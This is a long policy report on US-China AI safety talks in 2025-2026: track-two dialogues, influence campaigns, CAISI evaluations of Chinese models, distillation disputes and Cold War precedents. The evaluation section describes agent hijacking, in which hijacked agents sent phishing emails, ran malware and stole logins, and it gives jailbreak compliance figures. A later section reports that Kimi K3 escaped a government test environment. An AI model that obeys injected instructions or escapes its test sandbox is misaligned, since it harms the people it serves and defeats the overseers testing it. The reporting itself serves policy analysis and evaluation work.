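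Even full agreement among scientists is not binding on anyone. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Five weeks later Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act on it.

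The organisers mostly accept these limits. Edelman said a track-two group can never claim more access than an official one, but he hopes it contributes better ideas than governments would otherwise have. He also said the talks depend on mutual interest, not trust, so suspicion between the governments does not make them pointless. This is a good answer to people who expect the experts to settle disputes, but a weaker one to the charge that nobody uses their ideas, because deniability makes that charge almost impossible to check.

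Several organisers of unofficial talks have pushed for official ones. Singer, who convenes track-two meetings, wrote before the Beijing summit that there would "never be a good time" for AI diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that "it matters a lot" to have an official dialogue with Beijing's consent, China Daily reported.

### Proposals for the SI Dialogue

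Unofficial contacts increased before the 2026 summits. In April a team from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* project spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI, and reported common ground. By September an informal network of dialogues linked think tanks and universities in the two countries, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

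Xiao published the most detailed proposals for the official dialogue on 3 September, three weeks before Xi went to Washington:

- name categories of critical infrastructure that both sides would protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks;
- write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities;
- set up a joint technical working group on testing, incident reporting and responsible release;
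- designate emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later become a fuller crisis channel.

Xiao would start the dialogue with misuse by non-state actors, which she considers the most promising subject. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington's tighter chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue.

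Sun wants to extend the nuclear principle to more countries and weapons. The United States and China could encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, or take it to the United Nations. They could also apply it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, and track-two experts could work out which ones should come first. He would also divide nuclear deployment and decision-making into steps and look for the risks in each.

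The governments have since agreed on something close to Xiao's contact points, though American officials were already working on the incident channel. The military understanding Bessent described in November goes beyond nuclear weapons, as Sun suggested, but nobody has published the kind of definition Sun wanted experts to prepare. Neither government has publicly adopted the protected categories, the negative lists or the working group.

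### What would show that the talks matter

General phrases in official texts can't show whether the expert talks had any influence, because both governments have talked about human control for years. A specific idea would be easier to trace. If an official text protected Xiao's categories of infrastructure, or defined a reportable incident in words that first appeared in an expert paper, the experts would have a strong claim to some of the credit.

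It would also be good evidence if either side added members of the Brookings-Tsinghua or IDAIS groups to its SI Dialogue delegation alongside the trade officials. IDAIS could strengthen its case by persuading a Chinese company such as DeepSeek and an American one such as OpenAI to adopt the same red line and let outsiders test whether their models cross it.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held about three rounds of dialogue between January 2025 and June 2026, when their governments were mostly not talking about AI. That continuity already has some value. The meetings will have done what their organisers intended if the SI Dialogue lapses and officials later resume from a text the experts kept working on. In 2026, officials largely started again from nothing, and if they do so again, the governments will not have used the experts' discussions.

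## How propaganda and mutual accusation affect safety talks

Experts and officials discuss AI safety mostly behind closed doors. In public, each country accuses the other of covert influence, hacking and theft, and some of these accusations rest on good evidence. The accusations have not stopped the official talks so far, but they have made it easier for people in both countries to dismiss a warning about AI as a rival's trick, which could do serious harm in an emergency.

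### Covert campaigns on both sides

The best evidence about Chinese campaigns comes from OpenAI, because some operators used ChatGPT and the company could read their requests. Its June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned.

The group called "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. Its members wrote their requests in Chinese and posed as Americans online. They asked for comic strips and short comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills, and the posts appeared on X next to links to genuine news stories.

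The "Tech and Tariffs" group made cartoons attacking American trade policy and technological dominance. Its instructions allowed Trump in the cartoons but not Xi. One member called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. Accounts that OpenAI linked to this group also falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data.

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the two campaigns' posts and put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far a campaign spreads.

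OpenAI disrupted ten malicious operations over three months in the spring of 2025, and four of them probably came from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In February 2026 the company reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider effort against critics, which OpenAI judged to be "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

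OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it needs the data centres that the Chinese posts attacked. Its co-founder Greg Brockman has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund linked to the nonprofit Build American AI. In May, Wired reported that Build American AI was behind a covertly funded campaign to promote AI and stoke fear of China. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used the Wired report as evidence that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat. Beijing can truthfully cite the campaign as American propaganda, although it was private and aimed at Americans, and so isn't equivalent to work for a Chinese provincial government.

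The US government has run covert campaigns too. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to spread negative stories about Xi's government on Chinese social media, using fake identities. In 2025 his second administration closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The public now depends more on companies like OpenAI to expose Chinese campaigns as a result, and Beijing can dismiss these companies' findings more easily because they compete with Chinese ones.

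The two governments also accuse each other of hacking. On 26 August 2026, the US National Security Agency and the FBI warned that a Chinese-linked group called QTFY was attacking military and critical infrastructure targets (NSA, 2026). China accused the United States of hacking a state-funded university in 2022, and in 2025 of breaking into the centre that keeps China's national time. Each side therefore enters talks on AI and cybersecurity believing that the other has already broken into its networks.

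### Political control of Chinese chatbots

Chinese law requires public chatbots to pass content tests before launch, which makes political control part of a model's design. This also affects users outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen and one from Baidu, in which testers set their location to New York and asked each the same questions in Chinese. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official line. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official viewpoint. It warned that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing where the underlying model came from.

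This is a fair reason for a foreign government to test Chinese models for political bias. But it makes safety talks harder when the same office tests for both political bias and dangerous weaknesses and publishes the results together.

### What the American evaluations measured

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the main results.

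Two of them concern security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to bypass its safeguards. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

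CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models when tested on a set of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

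The hijacking result should interest Beijing, because an agent that steals passwords harms Chinese users as much as American ones. But a Chinese official who cited it would be endorsing a document that treats obedience to Chinese law as a defect and advertises American products. The security findings would be much easier to discuss if CAISI had published them separately, and the political findings would be just as valid in their own report.

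CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, also tested both censorship and technical ability. For each censorship question, the testers had a list of Party talking points and measured the share that the model's answer repeated. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The technical tests covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests but was far behind it on hacking.

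The 2026 evaluations are narrower, and the results published in May for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover only capability and cost. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It then rated models and tasks on a common scale, so that models could be compared even if they took different tests. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

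In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

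| Evaluation | Security or hacking result | Political measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Most secure model 12 times more likely to obey hijackers; 94 percent compliance under a jailbreak, against 8 percent | Four times as many Party narratives as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 40 percent on the Cybench hacking test, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5 | Matched 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English |
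| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 32 percent on hard hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5 | None in the published results |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models | None, as the assessment covered only hacking |

The later results are a better basis for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed because they drop the political measure. However, the published V4 results also leave out vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaking, which matters more for safety than a capability ranking does. CAISI still works under instructions to assess "adversary" AI systems, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that it publishes its findings for their benefit.

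### Distillation

The dispute over distillation of American models is more about theft than propaganda, but both governments have conducted it in public. In April 2026, weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

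The fullest version of the accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around American blocks on Chinese users by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies also said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

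China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. China threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress its companies, but repeated in the same statement that it was willing to hold the AI dialogue.

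The ministry defended the practice more than it denied the facts. Its best point is that Americans are free to learn from Chinese open-weight models. But the cases differ because Moonshot releases Kimi's weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic doesn't allow access from China. The charge of double standards would be stronger if American companies had evaded a Chinese ban.

The agencies' advice to American companies could directly affect safety work. They recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect of distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. A Chinese researcher testing an American model for dangerous behaviour also sends thousands of unusual requests. If the company mistook this for distillation, the researcher would unknowingly get altered answers, and any comparison with American test results would be useless. An agreed list of accounts for safety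 testing would solve this, though the companies would have to trust the people on it.

### Safety warnings treated as enemy tricks

American advocates of slower AI development now face accusations of serving China. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) collects examples from the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Elon Musk called a former Anthropic employee's public resignation post a "psy-op", or psychological operation. White House adviser David Sacks said that China has no comparable "doomer" groups, and took this as a sign that the American campaign for a pause is manufactured. Trump described a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China".

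OpenAI's June findings support a small part of this. Chinese operators did post against data centres, but they repeated a complaint Americans already had, and almost nobody saw the posts. OpenAI described no posts calling for a pause in AI development. Sacks's argument is also weak because the Chinese state makes public protest movements very difficult, so their absence is little evidence of what Chinese people think of the risks. Chinese scientists have signed on to red lines much like those the American campaigners want.

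Beijing treats American warnings in much the same way. Chinese officials at first thought Claude Mythos was hype, and later called Amodei's proposal to slow down "fearmongering". Watching America's *China Has Slammed the US for 'Fearmongering' around AI* (2026) reports in its headline that Beijing is also concerned.

An American official who proposed a joint slowdown could expect critics at home to accuse them of helping China and critics in Beijing to call them an enemy. These attacks do the most damage to the case for binding limits. An incident channel or a comparison of tests is less vulnerable to them, because neither would require anyone to slow down.

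### Incidents as ammunition

The incident channel creates a different danger, that one government will mistake the other's true warning for a trick. This cannot happen yet, because neither government has said that the channel works. Two incidents from 2026 suggest how a government might respond to such a warning.

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. The news came from an American cybersecurity firm, Frontier Security, which took it as a sign of insufficient cyber controls. American models had escaped in similar ways. A month later, American security agencies accused the model's maker of theft. If Chinese officials had first learned of the escape from an official American alert, they would have had good reason to wonder whether it was a safety warning or part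 of a campaign against a successful competitor.

The other case, which embarrassed Washington, involved an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help interpret intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found the mistake. One source told CNN that the error "almost started a war". The incident happened in the spring, and the public learned of it through the press in September.

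*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, used the story to argue for working with Washington on AI safety. It appeared on 20 September, the day Bessent proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. An accident that makes one side look bad can therefore help talks if the other side wants them.

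A government is more likely to believe an alert it can check. The sender could include the name and version of the model, the network addresses involved and a record of what the model did. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, the Chinese side could rerun the test itself. Without such details, the recipient would have to take the sender's word at a time when it has strong reason to doubt it.

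### How each side explains the talks at home

Each government has told its public that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said in May that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Trump wanted the talks because he feared losing his advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Global Times wrote that "the United States' panic makes sense". Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, called the meeting an election tactic and predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen also thought Washington wanted global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries.

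Claiming to negotiate from strength can help at first, because it makes it easier for a leader to enter talks. It causes trouble later, when agreement requires a concession. If Americans believe that China came to the table out of weakness, any American concession looks unnecessary, and the same is true in reverse. The differences between the two governments' readouts probably also help each side appear strong, since each can leave out whatever would look like a concession.

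The September summit produced a channel and an exchange of views, close to what Chen had predicted. Neither leader had to give up much politically at home for these, so they offer little evidence about how either would defend a real sacrifice.

### Officials who look soft

Fear of looking weak may already be shaping American policy, though the closest public case concerns chips rather than the safety talks. In early November, Treasury Secretary Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer. Curi and Caputo (2026) first reported the confrontation in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. American officials suspected that Megaspeed had sent advanced chips to China, and the Treasury wanted Commerce to put it on the Entity List, which restricts American companies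 from supplying listed firms. Lutnick made no immediate commitment, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026).

Neither account describes any punishment, such as an official losing a post for being soft on China, and Bessent later played down the disagreement. The incident is more interesting because Bessent, who made the accusation, runs the AI dialogue with Beijing. Within days of the confrontation, he gave his New York speech about what the two countries could do together. His hard line on chips may protect him from accusations of weakness when he negotiates on safety. If so, the information conflict doesn't prevent such talks but limits who can lead them, because an official without that protection might not dare to try.

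### Keeping accusations out of the room

The strongest evidence that leaders can separate these matters is the order of events in 2026.

| Accusation | What happened next in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| April: the White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation. | May: Trump and Xi agree to hold an AI dialogue. |
| 21 July: Bessent says there is evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. | 23 July: Trump confirms that he and Xi will discuss AI in September. |
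| 8 September: three US agencies name six Chinese companies, and Beijing threatens countermeasures. | 20 September: Bessent proposes the alert system. 24 September: Trump and Xi meet, and both governments then announce the channel. |
| November: allegations of Chinese spying involve Nvidia's then chief executive. | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent reports an understanding on military AI. |

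The Nvidia case was the hardest test because it involved espionage, AI chips and a man who had attended both earlier summits. ChinaTechNews reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and "a smear", and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. Bessent did not mention the case in his New York speech. After Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi had not discussed it, according to AsiaOne.

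American officials also deliberately kept chip controls out of the alert system that Bessent proposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

This sequence shows that public accusations don't make agreement impossible, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The two sides agreed only to things that required little of them, and nobody can tell what they might have agreed to in a calmer year. Bessent is also the only source for what the presidents left unsaid, and he had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success. Even if his account is accurate, the presidents may have postponed their quarrel rather than set it aside.

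Neither side had yet punished the other over distillation when the governments agreed on the channel. Beijing had threatened countermeasures only if Washington took action, not over statements alone. Sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek would be a much harder test than an advisory was of whether safety talks can stay separate from the distillation dispute.

### Could the two countries agree on AI-made propaganda?

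A broad agreement against AI-made propaganda looks very unlikely because the two governments don't agree on what counts as propaganda. Beijing's list of harmful content includes criticism that American law protects, so a promise to suppress "harmful information" would commit Washington to something its constitution forbids. Washington might call an ordinary Chinese state broadcast propaganda, while Beijing would regard it as news.

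A narrower promise would avoid this problem. Each government could agree not to run fake accounts that pose as the other country's citizens. This would not restrict open broadcasting or political speech. Both the CIA and Chinese agencies would have to give up this tactic, and each side would have to believe that the other had done so.

Checking compliance would be difficult. OpenAI caught two Chinese campaigns because their operators used its product. It has also reported that Chinese doctrine for such work favours running Chinese open-weight models on the operators' own machines. Outsiders could not read the requests made to those models. Beijing could also blame a private contractor or a provincial office for any campaign that came to light. Soviet disinformation raised similar problems of denial long before AI.

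The most realistic promise would cover the safety talks themselves, with each government agreeing not to fabricate evidence of an AI incident or publish the other's alerts without consent. A lie about an incident would be easier to expose than an anonymous cartoon, because the other side would have its own records of what happened. Both governments would also have a selfish reason to comply, since one that faked an alert could not expect anyone to act on its next one.

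### Signs that the conflict is blocking agreement

A delayed meeting would not prove that accusations are disrupting safety talks, because tariffs, elections and scheduling can also delay them. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing cancelled a round of the SI Dialogue and cited sanctions over distillation, or if Washington cancelled one and cited a hacking or influence campaign. A round held within weeks of such sanctions would be the best sign yet that the two governments are keeping the talks separate from these disputes.

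The incident channel is a more exact test of whether a safety measure can survive mistrust. It will have failed if one government sends a specific warning and the other publicly calls it a smear without checking the technical details, or if officials leak an alert to embarrass the country that sent it. After such a leak, few laboratories would want their failures reported through the channel.

Smaller signs may come sooner. American security evaluations of Chinese models might again include political scores, just as the two sides try to compare testing methods. An American negotiator might lose a post, or a Chinese expert might disappear from the talks, after critics at home accuse them of helping the enemy. If officials in either capital refuse to propose safety measures in private because they expect that accusation, the conflict will be blocking agreement even while the meetings continue.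 Outsiders may learn of it only years later, from the officials' own accounts.

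## What the Cold War shows about agreements between hostile powers

Washington and Beijing have kept talking despite the accusations of 2026, but that is only one year. The Cold War is a longer test of whether hostile powers can cooperate. For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other, spread lies about each other and prepared for nuclear war, yet they also made agreements on crisis communications, nuclear tests, ships, biological weapons and missiles, and worked together to wipe out smallpox.

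Soviet jamming of Western radio, which meant broadcasting noise on the stations' frequencies, is a rough measure of how bitter the propaganda was at a given time. Lipien's *Jamming Was a Sign of Effectiveness of Western Broadcasts* reports that Moscow did not jam the Voice of America, the BBC or West Germany's Deutsche Welle from 19 June 1963 until August 1968, or from 1973 to 1980. It jammed Radio Liberty, an American-funded station aimed at Soviet listeners, continuously from March 1953 to November 1988.

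### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. To save time, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he was withdrawing his missiles. On 20 June 1963, diplomats in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It required each government to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

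The hotline between Washington and Moscow was easy to separate from the rivalry because it did not limit any weapons and neither side could gain from a war that began by mistake. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step". It was also easy to check because operators exchanged test messages around the clock and would soon notice a dead line. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship.

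The Americans wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The memorandum did not define an emergency, and it did not need to, because the leaders themselves decided when to write. The AI incident channel would be harder to run without definitions, because its warnings would have to start with company engineers and officials far below the two presidents.

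The test ban took much longer. Negotiators had argued since 1958 about banning all nuclear explosions, and they were stuck on underground ones, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites seven times a year, but Moscow regarded the inspectors as spies, and Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections. Each country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space with its own instruments.

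Once the negotiators in Moscow had narrowed the subject, they finished in under two weeks, and the foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. But both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after that date, underground. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

Of the Cold War cases, June 1963 best fits the idea of a truce in propaganda. On 10 June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. The Soviet leadership let the Voice of America broadcast it without jamming and printed the full text in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, according to PBS's *Cold War Turning Point*. Khrushchev later called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Moscow then stopped jamming the Voice of America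 altogether on the day before the hotline agreement.

Moscow's pause in jamming may have made agreement easier, but the same decision to improve relations could equally have produced both the pause and the agreements. Rimantas Pleikys, a former Lithuanian communications minister whom Lipien quotes, thinks Moscow suspended the jamming for propaganda purposes.

### What Pugwash contributed

Scientists had also tried to solve the inspection problem unofficially. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs, including some who advised their governments. At a meeting in London in September 1962, participants discussed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, nicknamed "black boxes", which would record tremors on each side's territory without foreign staff. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, credited the Pugwash meeting with the idea, and offered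 to accept three such stations.

Pugwash's proposal to monitor tests with black boxes went from an unofficial meeting into a leader's letter in less than four months. There is no equally specific example from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The final treaty did not include the black boxes, because it left out the tests they would have monitored. Pugwash helped keep the talks alive and taught each side's scientists how the other side thought about inspection, but its proposal was not the compromise that ended the dispute.

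### Did Washington share its nuclear locks?

Some people who want the United States to share AI safety methods with China cite another episode from these years. They say Washington gave Moscow the technology for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about American safeguards, and officials hoped that Moscow would take similar precautions. There is much weaker evidence that Washington also gave the Soviets designs or hardware. Nobody can cite a signed agreement for such a transfer, as they can for the hotline, and Soviet engineers built their own locks.

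The episode is decent evidence for telling a rival that a safeguard exists and why it is worth having, but poor evidence for transferring the safeguard itself. It is therefore not a good precedent for giving Chinese laboratories American code.

### Rules for ships, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, sometimes collided, and aimed guns at each other to see how the other crew would react. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in late 1970. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, and the US navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement on 25 May. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks to naval staffs who discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. The navies finished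 their work even though Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading, that same May.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to stay clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. The Federation of American Scientists lists three procedures that support these rules: each side gives three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and sends a delegation to a yearly review. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships, but neither the agreement nor the protocol limited the size of either fleet.

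The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of the other ship saw every violation. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, cites a list of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American ships and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The agreement gave officers a regular review where they could complain about such incidents and settle them before they reached presidents. The U.S. Navy reported that American and Russian officers still held the review in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

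The standard history of the agreement is by David Winkler, a US naval historian. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, objected that he had used virtually no Russian sources, so the Soviet navy's reasons are less certain than the American ones. The agreement didn't cover propaganda. Moscow was jamming the Voice of America on the day of the signing and continued until 1973.

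### The germ weapons treaty and the secret programme

In July 1969 Britain presented a draft treaty to ban germ weapons, and that November Nixon ended the American programme and backed the British draft. Moscow dropped its opposition in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the superpowers removed the draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

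At the end of 1971, as the treaty banning biological weapons was being finished, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including reserve plants that could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Biological weapons had seemed an ideal subject to separate from the rivalry, because the United States had already given them up and generals on both sides thought them far less useful than nuclear weapons.

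Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to domestic ambition. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the leadership would sooner fund weapons than medicine. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon. When their health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told the scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still doing the same work.

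Propaganda and deception mattered more here than in any other case. Moscow had falsely accused the United States of germ warfare since 1949. After 1969 an American double agent told Soviet intelligence that Washington was secretly continuing its germ warfare programme. The FBI and the US Army spread this lie without telling the rest of the government. The White House learned of it in early 1971, and the double agent's messages stopped by the middle of the year.

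Historians are unsure how much damage the American lie did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials, the lie had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if Moscow had already decided to cheat and the lie only influenced what it produced.

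Western governments had no reliable way to find out about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in October 1989 provided proof of the programme. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal Soviet documents on the cover-up. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories, but the negotiations on access had collapsed by 1996.

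### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, persuaded the World Health Organization to try to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. From 1967 an American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign, with staff and money from the United States. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

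The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to eradicate smallpox, and neither lost anything if the other succeeded. Checking for cases also suited every government. Health workers searched villages and offered rewards for reports, and international commissions certified each region only after two years without a case. A government could hide an outbreak for a while, but the disease would then spread to neighbouring countries.

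The Soviet Union and the United States saved millions of lives by working together to eradicate smallpox, while Soviet scientists were turning the virus into a weapon. According to Zilinskas, smallpox escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea in the early 1970s, infected a scientist on a passing research ship and then killed several people in the ship's home port. Soviet propaganda accused the Americans of germ warfare throughout the eradication campaign. A joint safety project is therefore weak evidence of a partner's good intentions, though it can still be well worth doing.

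### Missiles and the AIDS story, 1987

By July 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had begun spreading a story that American scientists created the AIDS virus, according to *Disinformation Squared*. In September 1985 it told allied services that it wanted foreigners to blame the virus on secret Pentagon experiments with biological weapons, as History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* shows. The Soviet Union was then running the world's largest biological weapons programme. *Pravda* printed a cartoon making the accusation in October 1986, and the State Department reproduced it on the cover of *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987). The CBS Evening News carried the story to American viewers in March 1987.

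The two governments were meanwhile negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both issues came up when Secretary of State George Shultz met Gorbachev in Moscow on 23 October 1987. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of a Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and the US Secretary* (1987) records that Gorbachev thought they could soon finish the missile treaty and proposed that both sides stop deploying the missiles on 1 November. Shultz also challenged him about the AIDS story, according to East Carolina University. A week later the newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that anyone had made the virus. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scientists Decry AIDS Charges* reported that Roald Sagdeyev, a leading Soviet physicist, told reporters no serious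 scientist had ever suggested it.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December, and the Americans do not seem to have made it conditional on Moscow dropping the AIDS story. Their leverage was scientific cooperation, a smaller thing that Moscow wanted. According to Hi-story Lessons, a senior American official threatened in the summer of 1987 to suspend it over the campaign. The same account describes "media disarmament" talks, in which each side complained about the other's coverage and they agreed to set up a hotline for correcting mistakes.

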